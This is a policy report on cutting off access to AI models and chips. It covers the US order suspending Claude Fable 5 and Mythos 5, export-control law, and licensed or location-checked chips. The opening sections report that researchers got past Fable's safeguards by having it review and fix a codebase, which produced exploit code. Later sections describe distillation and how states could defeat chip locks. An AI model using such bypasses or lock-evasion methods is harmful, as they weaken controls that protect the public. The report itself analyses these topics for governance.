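Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which were the same underlying model, on 9 June 2026. Fable had strong safeguards against misuse and was open to the public, while Mythos had fewer and went only to a few partners for defensive cybersecurity work. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), researchers at Amazon had found a way to get past Fable's safeguards and have it identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case it also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. The US government learned of the researchers' report.

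At 5:21 pm Eastern time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter ordering it to suspend access to both models for "any foreign national, whether inside or outside the United States", including its own foreign employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) adds that the letter gave no details of the security concern. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that a US official had confirmed the Commerce Department sent the letter.

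CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* makes clear that the order allowed Anthropic to keep serving Americans. But the order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality as they logged in. Within hours it had disabled both models for everyone, while its other models stayed available.

The two sides disagree about how dangerous the bypass was and what happened before the letter. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) describes both accounts. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said that a trusted partner had demonstrated a bypass that enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". He said that the administration had asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic had refused. Anthropic said the government had offered only verbal evidence of a narrow bypass, which consisted of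 asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws.

Anthropic's later tests support its view of the danger. Every model it tried could produce the same exploit demonstration, including Anthropic's small Claude Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese company Moonshot's Kimi K2.7. Anthropic stood to benefit from that result, but it named the models, and officials who had the Amazon report could repeat the tests. The tests don't show whether Anthropic had turned down an earlier request, and neither of its statements mentions one.

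The order lasted 18 days. On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos to a group of American organisations, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both models. Fable was back online worldwide the next day (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). According to DW, citing a letter that Reuters had seen, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that he had lifted the restrictions after Anthropic agreed to several terms, including to look for security problems proactively and deal with them.

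Although the order cut off foreigners, the concessions all came from Anthropic, an American company. Anthropic says it trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, to block the technique in the Amazon report. The classifier stops the technique in more than 99 per cent of cases but also blocks harmless coding requests more often. The company also promised the government earlier access to important new models, prompt notice of serious bypasses, and staff and computing power for joint research.

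### Was it legal?

The Commerce Department has not published the legal basis for the order. Rozenshtein thinks it most likely relied on the Export Administration Regulations, which cover intangible technology as well as goods. Under these rules, releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as an export to that person's home country, which would explain why the order extended to Anthropic's staff. The department can also send a company an "is informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement at once, without the usual public consultation. It had already used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China. Rozenshtein and the law firm Greenberg Traurig describe the Anthropic order as the first known use of export controls of this kind.

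The law fits the order best where it covers model weights, which are a technology that somebody could export. The Biden administration put certain weights on the control list in January 2025. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reports that the Trump administration said in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, but did not formally remove the entry for weights until November 2026. The entry was therefore still on the list in June, though unenforced. But Fable's weights never left Anthropic's servers, so a control on them would have affected the company's foreign employees and no ordinary users. Rozenshtein points out that those employees might include researchers needed to fix the problem.

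The government could also argue that some of the model's answers are controlled technology because they contain information necessary for a cyberattack. That might justify blocking those answers. To justify blocking a foreigner who wants help with a cover letter, the government would also have to argue that Anthropic's filters were too weak to separate the two kinds of request, and the parties disagreed about that.

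It is doubtful that using a hosted model counts as an export. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) concluded in January 2009 that providing computing power through the cloud was not subject to the export rules, and confirmed this in 2014. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, a client alert from the law firm Wiley, explains that the bureau also did not consider the use of hosted software an export, as long as the foreign user couldn't download the program or obtain its code, a licence key or controlled technology. On that reading, somebody in Paris who types a question into Fable has not received an export. Anthropic objected to the order but obeyed it, which left the question open.

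### Fast and complete, but not selective

Anthropic withdrew two models from every user in one evening, much faster than any other form of revocation allows. Unlike the aircraft lessors, it didn't need cooperation from anyone outside the company.

The conditions were easy, though. The models were three days old, so probably few customers depended on them yet, and most could go back to whatever they had used the week before. Anthropic's previous best public model, Claude Opus 4.8, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 were both still running, and the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other companies' models with comparable cyber abilities. A tax office that had built its systems around one model for two years would have faced much more disruption over the same fortnight.

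The June case probably makes hosted access look less selective than it is. An order that sorts people by nationality is about the hardest kind for a supplier to carry out, since a consumer service doesn't know its users' nationality. A ministry, by contrast, signs a contract and has known accounts, which the supplier can close without disturbing anyone else.

After the cutoff, the hard part is keeping the ministry's staff from getting back in through private accounts, a company in a third country or a reseller. Anthropic sells Fable directly and through Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds, and it had to restore access on each of them after the order ended. A supplier that wants to exclude one state must rely on each reseller to know who its own customers are. Some users will get through, at least for a while. In June nobody could, but only because no one was permitted to use the model.

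No state resisted either. Anthropic was obeying its own government and controlled the servers. A foreign government that lost access could have fined Anthropic's local office or harassed its staff, but it couldn't have made servers in America run the models. Allied governments asked for access instead. According to Chavez, G7 leaders reportedly discussed a channel through which vetted allies and firms could regain access to the models.

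A supplier can also restrict a service without an order from its government. Chavez gives the example of SpaceX, which limited Ukraine's use of its Starlink satellite internet on its own authority.

### The prosecutor's email

A sanction against a named person can produce a much narrower cut-off. The United States sanctioned Karim Khan, the prosecutor of the International Criminal Court, over the court's arrest warrant for the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu. Khan then reportedly lost access to his Microsoft-hosted email.

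Microsoft told the British Parliament that the court, not Microsoft, had decided to disconnect Khan. According to later reporting, Microsoft had warned the court that it would lose the service entirely unless it cut him off. Microsoft then acknowledged that its testimony was inaccurate and corrected it. Chavez, who recounts the dispute, thinks the exact sequence of events matters less than the fact that one American sanction put the court's email at risk.

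If the later reports are right, Microsoft may not have needed to disable Khan's account itself, because it could threaten to cut off the whole service and leave the court to remove him. This approach avoids the problem Anthropic had, since the customer knows which account belongs to whom. But it works only on a customer that would rather lose one user than the whole service. A government told to disconnect its own intelligence agency might pretend to comply, and the supplier would have trouble checking.

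### What the user keeps

A cut-off stops future answers but doesn't affect those a user has already saved. Translations remain readable, and programs the model wrote keep running. If a military cyber unit has used a hosted model to find flaws in a neighbour's power grid, closing the unit's account does not erase its list of those flaws.

The supplier may at least know what is on the list. Anthropic keeps Fable customers' data for 30 days, partly to investigate attempts to bypass the safeguards. If it found such an attempt in time, it could warn the owners of the power grid. A supplier whose model runs on a customer's own disconnected machines has no such record.

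Saved answers can also help build a substitute. In a technique called distillation, engineers ask a strong model many questions and train another model to give similar answers. Ten million answers of 500 words each take up about 30 gigabytes, which fits on a phone. The trained model usually does worse on questions unlike those in the collection, but it runs on the state's own machines, where the supplier can't switch it off.

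Suppliers can forbid distillation in their contracts and look for accounts that send suspiciously systematic questions. They have to catch distillation while it is happening, because closing the account doesn't stop a state from training a model on the answers it has already saved. A state that expects to lose access therefore has good reason to start collecting answers early.

How much a user loses also depends on what rival suppliers offer for the same task. Foreigners who wanted to repeat the exercise in the Amazon report lost nothing in June, because Kimi K2.7 could do it. The partners using Mythos lost more. Anthropic describes that model as better than any other at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities, and better than all but the most skilled human experts.

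### When the supplier's machines are on foreign soil

A supplier that runs a data centre in the recipient state can close accounts there just as it does at home, but the state can respond by seizing the building.

Whoever acts first has a large advantage. A supplier that expects trouble can erase the weights from the foreign machines over the network. If it stored them encrypted, it only has to destroy the key, which takes seconds. It loses nothing of value because it has other copies at home.

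But the command has to arrive while the site is still connected. A state that planned the seizure would cut the cables before it announced anything. Its engineers would find running servers with the weights already loaded. Whether the engineers could read the weights would depend on how well the processors protect their memory. They might also find the supplier's local staff, who know the passwords. Russian airline managers had to consider that they could be charged with treason for helping foreign lessors, and a technician in a seized data centre might face similar pressure.

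Even if a supplier erased everything in time, it would still lose the chips. The state could wipe the servers and run an open model on them, unless the chips had some kind of lock of their own.

Europe's sovereign clouds are meant to make an American cut-off harder. Microsoft has pledged to challenge any order to suspend its European operations, and it keeps a copy of its code in Switzerland for European partners to use if it has to stop service. Chavez argues that these measures can slow a cut-off and make it harder to hide, but cannot prevent one, because a sanctions order overrides a contract. With the Swiss copy, a partner that also had servers and trained staff could perhaps keep an old version of the service running without updates, so that it degraded slowly instead of stopping at once.

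### What the Gulf agreements promise

Only an outline of the safeguards for American data centres in the Gulf is public. In 2024 Microsoft and G42, the Emirati company building the Abu Dhabi campus, agreed governance terms. A later partnership between the American and Emirati governments added security standards, audits and joint oversight. Chavez says these terms mostly guard against diversion, the transfer of American technology to users the United States has not approved.

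Audits are useful against diversion, because a host that wants more chips has a reason to let the auditors in and pass the inspection. They are much less useful against seizure, because a government that has decided to keep the chips can refuse to let the auditors in. None of the terms Chavez describes specifies what would happen to the chips in that case.

The United States has also promised the UAE continued access to American chips as long as the country keeps to the security terms. Officials called that promise "ironclad" after the partnership's first working-group meeting in spring 2026. However, it is not a law, and it covers only the supply of chips, so it is not a general guarantee against cut-offs.

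### Data centres that serve Chinese companies

Even if nobody seizes a foreign data centre, its operator may legally own chips and rent them to a customer whom the United States would not let buy them. For years Chinese companies could use advanced American chips this way without importing any. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 restricts the practice. According to BIS (2026), it is meant to stop customers from using remote computing in third countries to get round existing controls.

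The rule requires a licence to export, re-export or transfer advanced AI chips knowing that they will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to certain companies. These are companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in Macau or a country under an American arms embargo, such as China, so they include a Chinese company's Singaporean subsidiary.

"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's speed multiplied by the length of the numbers it works with. Nvidia's H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is roughly 760 of those chips, or 95 eight-chip servers. Operators can't avoid the threshold by splitting a customer's computing across several sites if they work together as one system.

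The rule also covers a change of use. Suppose a Malaysian operator buys 5,000 chips to serve local banks, and two years later rents 1,000 of them to a Chinese AI company. Morrison Foerster explains that the operator would then need a licence, and so would a new owner that had no part in the original purchase.

BIS had been more cautious about data centres already in operation. In May 2026 it issued guidance but said that, "until further notice", the guidance did not require "bona fide operators" to stop using or servicing their chips. Holland & Knight (2026) noted that the guidance did not define a bona fide operator. Under the November rule, centres that already provide significant computing power to the restricted companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. Those that carry on without one may "face future export restrictions".

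That threat works more like Boeing's parts ban than like Anthropic's shutdown. The operator owns the chips, which will keep serving Chinese customers after the deadline unless the operator turns them away. The United States can most directly withhold the next shipment. An operator that plans to expand will probably comply, while one that already has all the chips it wants has less to lose by refusing.

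The *Remote Access Security Act*, a bill in the US Congress, would extend export control law to remote access. According to the law firm Baker McKenzie, it would cover a foreign person's use of a controlled item over a network, but only where the Commerce Secretary determines that the use could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy. The bill would probably give a future order like the one of June 2026 a firmer legal basis. Rozenshtein takes the House's view that the bill was needed as a sign that existing law may not cover remote access.

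The House passed the Remote Access Security Act by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026, according to The Lobby's *Remote Access Security Act*. The Senate referred it to the Banking Committee, where it remained in August, according to PolicySoup's *H.R. 2683 (119th) Passage Likelihood*. Congress may also deal with part of the problem through the annual defence bill. The committee's chairman, Tim Scott, agreed on 3 December to attach three other export-control bills to it. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that one of them, the AI Overwatch Act, also targets Chinese companies' remote use of advanced chips in overseas data centres.

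## AI chips that stop working without a renewed licence

The November 2026 export rule can block a data-centre operator's next shipment, but it can't stop the chips the operator already owns. Engineers have proposed chips that a supplier could stop, because they would work only with a valid licence from their maker or a government. Under this scheme, called offline licensing, each licence would expire after a set period or a set amount of work. Nobody yet sells an AI chip with full offline licensing, although several of the parts already exist.

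### How a licensed chip works

Offline licensing relies on digital signatures. The licensing authority, which could be the chip's maker or a regulator, keeps a secret number called a private key and publishes a matching public key. Only the private key can produce a signature, but anyone with the public key can check one. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which the factory gives each chip a permanent identity number and stores the authority's public key in memory that nobody can rewrite.

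A licence is a short file that identifies one chip, has its own serial number, sets how much use it allows and ends with the authority's signature. The operator can download it on any computer and carry it to the chip on a memory stick, so the chip never has to be online. The chip's firmware, or a separate security module, checks the file before accepting it. A forged licence fails because its signature doesn't match the public key, and a licence copied from another chip fails because it has the wrong identity number. An old licence fails because the chip stores the serial number of the last licence it accepted and accepts only higher ones.

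A meter inside the chip then counts down the allowance, which could be measured in days, electricity, data moved to and from memory, or calculations. James Petrie, who has designed one such system, favours clock cycles, the regular ticks that pace a chip's work, because they are fairly easy to count and hard to tamper with. A chip running at 1.5 billion cycles a second completes about 3.9 quadrillion cycles in 30 days.

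When the meter reaches zero, the chip stops or slows down. In a 2024 proposal from RAND, an American research organisation, an expired chip drops to 1 per cent of its normal performance, according to Ansari. The 100,000 chips held by the state in the earlier example would then do as much work as 1,000 unrestricted ones, which is enough for an intelligence service. An answer that normally takes ten seconds would take almost 17 minutes. That is too slow for a chatbot, but an agency could still use the chips to transcribe recorded phone calls.

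Ma and Forzani (2026), in *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance*, used a simulation of Nvidia's A100 chip to test ways of slowing a chip without stopping it. They want to restrain a dangerous AI system without shutting down everything else on the chip. They restricted the chip's use of its cache, a small, fast memory. Making the cache respond eight times more slowly cut the speed at which the chip wrote an answer by 80 per cent but barely affected how fast it read the question. Shrinking the cache slowed reading much more than writing. A supplier that wants to deny the capability altogether needs the chips to stop, because an 80 per cent cut would still leave the state with the equivalent of 20,000 chips.

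### Permission to continue or a command to stop

A remote lock like the one on the Melitopol harvesters fails if the owner disconnects the machine before the lock command arrives. A licensed chip stops working even if it is disconnected, because it can't receive its next licence. Engineers call this kind of mechanism a dead man's switch, after the handle that a train driver must hold to keep the train moving.

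To revoke the chips, the supplier only has to stop signing licences. It doesn't need access to the data centre or, as with a leased aircraft, help from a cooperative airport or local employee. However, it has to keep issuing licences for as long as it wants the chips to work. For 100,000 chips on 30-day terms, that is about 3,300 licences a day, which a single server could easily sign. But if the company that runs the licensing service went bankrupt and nobody took over, even its most loyal customers' chips would stop working.

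### How much computing the state keeps

A licence already on a chip stays valid until it expires, so revocation doesn't take full effect at once. If all 100,000 chips have 30-day licences and the supplier stops renewing them at a random moment, the chips will have an average of 15 days left. The state therefore keeps 100,000 × 15 = 1.5 million chip-days of computing. Meta used about 885,000 chip-days in the 54 days of Llama 3.1 training described earlier, so the state would have enough computing for a substantial project.

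If all the licences expire on the same day, a state that announces its decision just after a renewal keeps nearly 3 million chip-days, while a state whose supplier acts just before a renewal keeps almost none. Staggering the expiry dates removes this timing advantage for both sides. Half the chips then stop within 15 days and the rest within 30, so the state keeps about 1.5 million chip-days whenever the dispute begins.

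If the state has *N* chips on *T*-day licences and *k* unused spare licences for each chip, it keeps an average of *N* × (*T*/2 + *kT*) chip-days of use.

| Licence terms for 100,000 chips | Average time left | Computing left, in chip-days |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 12 hours | 50,000 |
| 7 days | 3.5 days | 350,000 |
| 30 days | 15 days | 1.5 million |
| 90 days | 45 days | 4.5 million |
| 1 year | 182.5 days | 18.25 million |
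| 30 days, with two spare licences per chip | 75 days | 7.5 million |

Spare licences can keep a chip working long after the authority stops issuing new ones, and a customer could have honest reasons to ask for them, such as an unreliable connection. Checking serial numbers prevents a chip from using a licence twice, but it doesn't prevent the operator from saving unused licences with higher numbers. One remedy is for the chip to generate a fresh random number and accept only a licence that contains it. The authority then can't issue a licence before the chip has generated the number, and it can refuse to issue the next one until the current one has nearly run out.

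Licences that count computing instead of days have a much bigger drawback, because a chip uses none of its allowance while it is switched off. If each chip has 15 days of full-speed work left on average, the state can run 1,000 chips at a time and keep the other 99,000 off until it needs their allowances. Its 1.5 million chip-days would then last 1,500 days, or just over four years. If each licence covered only one day's work, the chips would have half a day left on average, and the state could run 1,000 at a time for 50 days.

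A calendar deadline avoids that problem, but it needs a clock that the owner can't stop or turn back, even when the server is off. O'Gara and colleagues list real-time clocks and a secure power source among the components such systems may need. Clock cycles are easier to count, which is a good reason to use them to limit how large a model someone trains, but they are a poor way to limit how long a hostile state can run a model it already has.

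### Measuring where a chip is

Location verification is further along than licensing. A server at a known place sends the chip a random challenge. The chip signs a reply with its own private key, and the server measures how long the exchange takes. No signal travels faster than light, so the chip can be no farther away than half the round-trip time multiplied by the speed of light:

*d* ≤ *c* × *t* / 2

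Suppose a supplier sells a chip to a company in Kuala Lumpur, about 310 kilometres from a server in Singapore. If the server receives the chip's signed reply 5 milliseconds after sending a request, the chip is at most 300,000 km/s × 0.005 s ÷ 2 = 750 kilometres away. It can't be in Shenzhen, in southern China, because that is about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore and the round trip would take at least 17 milliseconds. A reply after 40 milliseconds would show only that the chip is within 6,000 kilometres, because a slow network could also cause the delay.

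Several servers give a better estimate, because the chip must lie within all the circles drawn around them. Assuming that signals travel at normal internet speeds makes the circles smaller, since light in a fibre covers only about 200,000 kilometres a second and cables rarely run straight. But the smaller circles are less secure, because, as O'Gara and colleagues point out, an unusually direct private connection could make a chip seem closer than it is. An owner can also easily delay a reply, but a regulator can treat any chip that fails to prove its location as suspicious.

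The method depends on the chip's private key staying inside the chip. If the owner could copy the key to another device, that device could answer from the approved address while the chip ran elsewhere.

Brass and Aarne, as summarised by Ansari, estimate that the several dozen servers the method needs would cost under $1 million to set up and run over several years. Dorsey's *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* (2026) reports demonstrations on Nvidia's H100 chips. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) describes an Nvidia product, Fleet Intelligence, that uses server data and signal delays to assess whether chips are in authorised places. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites an estimate from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, that such checks are accurate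 to about 20 miles at best. That is enough to tell Malaysia from China, but not to tell which country a data centre near a border is in.

Location verification can detect smuggling, but it doesn't disable the chips. Like the relocation locks on machine tools, it has no effect on a state that leaves its chips where the supplier delivered them. If that state cut the connection, the supplier would know only that the chips had stopped reporting their location. Some innocent customers' chips wouldn't report either, because those customers keep sensitive machines offline for security.

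A designer could combine the two methods by requiring proof of location to renew the licence. Brass and Aarne call a version of this region locking. Smuggled chips would then stop working because their licences would lapse.

### Four proposals and their readiness

*Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report from the Washington think tank CNAS, proposes putting a hardened security module on every high-performance data-centre AI chip. The module would block the chip unless the chip had valid, up-to-date firmware and, where required, a current licence. CNAS notes that leading chips already have many of the necessary features, because companies use these features to keep unauthorised software off phones and to check that servers are intact. It estimates that leading firms would need 18 months to four years to make the features secure enough.

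RAND's offline licensing would work in much the same way, with the fallback to 1 per cent described above. Ansari compares it to Intel On Demand, a commercial scheme in which customers buy licences to unlock certain processor functions. The scheme shows that a chip can enforce a licence against ordinary customers, but those customers lose only extra features if they don't pay, so they have little reason to try to bypass the restriction. RAND also proposed limiting fast connections to a fixed group of chips, to prevent anyone from joining them into a huge cluster. That could hinder training a new model, but it would hardly affect a state that runs a finished one on eight-chip servers.

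Petrie and colleagues propose a more ambitious design, the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee (FlexHEG). It would place a separate "guarantee processor" between the AI chip and the outside world and seal both in a tamper-resistant enclosure. Because this processor would inspect all instructions and data entering or leaving the chip, it could enforce more detailed rules than a licence that only switches the chip on or off. Breaking into the enclosure would erase the secrets stored inside and could permanently disable the chip by blowing tiny fuses. The designers are confident that "some variant of this proposal is technically feasible", but they expect early versions to compromise on security.

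Petrie has also designed a simpler off-switch with thousands of small security blocks spread across the chip. Each block controls some essential circuitry and disables it when the licence runs out. An attacker would have to defeat many blocks instead of one, but no sealed enclosure protects them.

Ansari's 2026 taxonomy rates 20 mechanisms on a four-point scale, from deployable now to speculative. It rates software location checks as "near-term", meaning they need engineering but no fundamental research. It rates off-switches and remote disablement as still requiring research and development, meaning the ideas are plausible but have no working prototypes. Ansari also rates remote disablement as politically speculative, because states may refuse to accept it.

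| Mechanism | What exists | What is missing | New silicon? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location check by signal delay | Demonstrations on H100s and Nvidia's software | Strong protection of the chip's key | No, for the software version |
| Licence in the firmware of current chips | Built-in keys, signed firmware and usage counters | A version that a determined owner can't bypass | No |
| CNAS's security module | Some of its components | The hardened module | Probably |
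| Petrie's off-switches | A detailed circuit design | A working prototype | Yes |
| FlexHEG | Open-source designs for the core of its processor | The full processor and its sealed enclosure | Yes |
| Slowing a chip through its cache | A simulation | A physical chip | Yes |

CNAS is right that many of the components are in use, but Ansari is also right that nobody has assembled them into a lock that would hold against a government. The H100's usage counters, for example, were meant for finding faults, and the chip's firmware can access them. They would be adequate for a cooperative cloud company but are a weak basis for controlling a hostile owner.

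### Chips that have already left

A supplier cannot add a secure lock to a chip that is already in someone else's possession. CNAS suggests that firmware updates could provide early versions of a licence for chips about to be exported to risky places. The maker could in principle also offer that firmware to owners of older chips, but a state that expected a dispute would have no reason to install it.

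New chips would take years to replace the old ones. Ansari cites an estimate that full on-chip metering would take 18 months to four years to develop, then another four years to become widespread. If the leading firms started in January 2027, metering would become widespread between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. At the failure rates of a well-run data centre, about half or more of the unlocked chips that states own today would still work by then. A lock could therefore let a supplier control future growth in the stock of chips long before it let the supplier control the whole stock.

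CNAS thinks only a few allied countries would have to cooperate, because together they control the supply chain for the most advanced chips. But if a rival country learned to make comparable chips without locks, buyers could choose those instead.

### Tampering by a state

A state that owns the chips can work on them in a laboratory, and the record of older locks gives little reason to expect the licence lock to hold. CNAS acknowledges that the commercial versions of these technologies mostly aren't designed to resist a well-funded attacker who has the hardware. O'Gara and colleagues note that an attacker wouldn't need to forge a licence if the meter or the slowdown mechanism were easier to defeat.

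The security of the licence depends largely on whether an attack has to be repeated for every chip. A firmware flaw might let an attacker unlock all 100,000 at once. If each chip instead took a technician a day of physical work, unlocking them all in a year of 250 working days would take 400 technicians. Four technicians could unlock 1,000 in the same time. Good physical protection could therefore prevent a state from running a large AI industry on revoked chips, but fail to stop an intelligence agency from using a smaller number.

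Ansari argues that absolute tamper resistance is unrealistic, so designers should aim for tamper evidence, meaning that any interference leaves marks an inspector can find. This approach follows the International Atomic Energy Agency's nuclear verification. CNAS also considers tamper evidence a useful intermediate step where occasional inspections are possible. Like the audits in the Gulf agreements, tamper evidence works only while the state still lets inspectors in.

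### Theft of the signing key

Anyone who stole the authority's private key could write valid licences for every chip that holds the matching public key, without opening any of the chips. Replacing the key is hard because the public key is stored in memory designed never to change. A designer could include a spare public key, but the chip would still need an instruction to reject the old one, and a state that had disconnected its chips wouldn't pass that instruction on.

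The supplier can limit the damage from a stolen key in advance. It can use a different key for each customer or country, so that one stolen key unlocks only some of the chips. It can also keep each key in a guarded device that signs licences but never reveals the key. Petrie and colleagues suggest that a licence could require approval from all, or a majority, of a chosen group of governments, so a thief would have to steal keys from several of them. This would also reassure a buyer who feared that one government might cut it off arbitrarily, but it would make revocation slower and less certain, since some members might keep approving licences for a friendly state.

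Banks and software companies already use these precautions, which would probably make theft rare. However, the supplier may not notice a theft for a long time. If the thief saved the key for a future dispute, the supplier would see nothing wrong until it stopped issuing licences and the chips kept working.

### An attacker who shuts down everyone's chips

Nvidia's main objection is that enemies could exploit a supplier's off-switch. Its *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* argues that such switches create single points of failure and would be "a gift to hackers and hostile actors". It cites the Clipper Chip, an American encryption chip from 1993 that gave the government a way to read protected messages. Researchers found serious flaws in that chip. The piece also compares a chip with a kill switch to a car whose dealer keeps a remote control for the parking brake.

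The argument that attackers could use a shutoff mechanism to disable chips is strongest against a chip that obeys a remote stop command, because an attacker who learned to send that command could disable thousands of chips at once. A licensed chip doesn't need to accept one. To disable it, an attacker would have to block renewals until its licence ran out, and the licensing authority could respond by sending licences another way, even by courier.

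A supplier that lets operators renew licences early protects them from outages, but gives a hostile state more time to use the chips after revocation. With 100,000 chips on staggered 30-day licences, a three-day failure of the licensing service would stop about 10,000 chips if operators renewed at the last moment. If they renewed every 15 days, each chip would always have between 15 and 30 days left, and no failure shorter than 15 days would stop any of them. But the average time left at revocation would rise from 15 to 22.5 days, giving a hostile state with all 100,000 chips 2.25 million chip-days of use.

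Nvidia also warns that its chips have many uses, including in medical scanners and air-traffic radar. Most proposals wouldn't cover those uses. CNAS wants licences mainly on specialised data-centre chips, and O'Gara and colleagues cite an estimate that high-end AI chips made up less than 0.00025 per cent of all chips produced as of 2023. A narrow scope lowers the risk but doesn't remove it, because hospitals also use software that runs in data centres. Nvidia also says, with good reason, that a flaw built permanently into hardware is hard to repair.

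### What a lock would cost

The circuits would take up little of the chip. Each of Petrie's security blocks needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would need at most 400 million, or 0.5 per cent of the 80 billion on an H100. Ma and Forzani's brake would add roughly 10,000 small storage circuits, which is negligible on a chip of that size.

FlexHEG could slow chips more, since everything that enters or leaves the chip has to pass through the guarantee processor. Ansari notes that nobody has published an estimate of the slowdown. Development would also take up engineers' time in a fast-moving industry, and buyers who distrust the lock might go elsewhere. CNAS suggests offering chip makers market access instead of subsidies. The US government could promise to relax some export limits for chips with approved protections, so that a firm could sell a locked chip where it can't now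 sell an unlocked one.

### The Chip Security Act

The US bill closest to requiring any of this is the *Chip Security Act*, which deals with chip location. Representative Bill Huizenga introduced it in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it on 26 March 2026, a week after US prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro with diverting Nvidia chips to China. The bill tracker wtfvote.us records the vote as 42 to 0 on its page *Chip Security Act*, but Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) reported a voice vote.

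*Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026), offered on 28 June, is a revised text for the House's annual defence bill. It gives the Commerce Secretary a year to require a "chip security mechanism" on the advanced AI chips it covers when they go abroad. The mechanism must allow reliable checks for illegal diversion. It can be a location check by signal delay, an on-site audit, or a regular declaration by an American company that all the chips are accounted for. The Secretary could set different requirements for different regions and buyers, keep a record of each chip's location and user, and waive the rules if they placed an undue burden on American competitiveness.

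Under one clause, the Chip Security Act does not direct the Secretary to require anything that may hinder a chip's functions, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism", or to mandate location checks that need physical changes to hardware. The clause doesn't prohibit a kill switch, and another clause preserves the Secretary's other enforcement powers. The CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, which supports the bill, therefore overstates the clause when it argues that the bill "explicitly forbids" kill switches.

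An earlier draft came closer to disabling chips. The House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), a marked-up version from July, includes a line about studying ways to "modify the functionality" of illicitly acquired chips. The line was apparently already marked for deletion, and the matching list in the June 2026 text omits it. The newer text still requires a study of ways to prevent unauthorised use, which could lead back to licences.

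As of early December 2026, the Act was not yet law. *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (Office of Senator Banks, 2026) reported in July, citing unnamed sources, that the Senate's defence bill would include the Act, the AI Overwatch Act and the MATCH Act. The full House had passed its own defence bill by mid-October (Cooper and Burke, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*, 2026). On 3 December, Senator Tim Scott cleared three chip bills, probably the same three, for the final package. *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (Political Wire, 2026) reported that this was the first time he had signalled support for them. Faisal reported that Scott's was the last approval needed and that Congress could release the package within days.

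### What Nvidia accepts

Nvidia has changed its public position on tracking chips' location but not on disabling them. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, says Nvidia representatives told him privately that the company could meet them. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), relaying an interview with MIT Technology Review, quotes their reaction as "yeah, of course we can do this". Foster said they never put it in writing, and Nvidia didn't respond to the magazine. But the demonstrations on H100s and Nvidia's software support his account, at least for checks that only need to identify a chip's country.

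On 30 November, Nvidia announced that it would require "neoclouds" (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence. The tool lets customers verify the identity and location of their chips for government audits, and it already covers more than 100,000 chips. Nvidia will also keep checking customers' sites after delivery. *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Bloomberg described the programme as a shift from Nvidia's past opposition to tighter controls. Nvidia gave no start date, according to Voltgrid News.

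The announcement doesn't mention any way to disable a chip. It also covers only cloud companies, so a state that bought chips for its own use might never have to run the tool. Nvidia can enforce the requirement by refusing further sales.

Foster told MIT Technology Review that he would introduce a bill in the new year requiring licences to operate advanced AI chips, with a check before a chip could connect. If the check happened only at connection, a state might avoid it by keeping its chips connected only to each other. To stop those chips, the law would have to require licences that expire inside the chip.

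## Protecting model weights that the recipient holds

Licensed chips would not protect the model itself, because a readable copy of the weights runs just as well on unlicensed chips elsewhere. Once a recipient state can read the file, the supplier can't recall it. The supplier also can't check whether the state has deleted it, because a supplier can test whether somebody has a file by asking for details that only its holder would know, but no test can show that somebody doesn't have one.

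A technique called proof of secure erasure comes closest to verifying deletion. An inspector makes a device fill its entire memory with random data, leaving no room for what it held before, and then return that data. But the test covers only that device, and the supplier doesn't know how many others hold a copy. SIPRI notes that authorities enforcing software export controls depend on special audits, which use digital forensics to detect and prove violations. Such auditors might find traces of copying on a ministry's servers, but only if the ministry gave them access.

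### What Anthropic could do to models on Pentagon systems

Court records from 2026 describe in unusual detail what a supplier can do to a model on a customer's closed systems. The US defence department, which now calls itself the Department of War, had used Claude Gov, Anthropic's models for national security customers, since March 2025. Anthropic refused to drop its terms prohibiting lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans, and in March 2026 Secretary Pete Hegseth designated the company a supply chain risk. The department then gave its staff 180 days to remove Anthropic's products.

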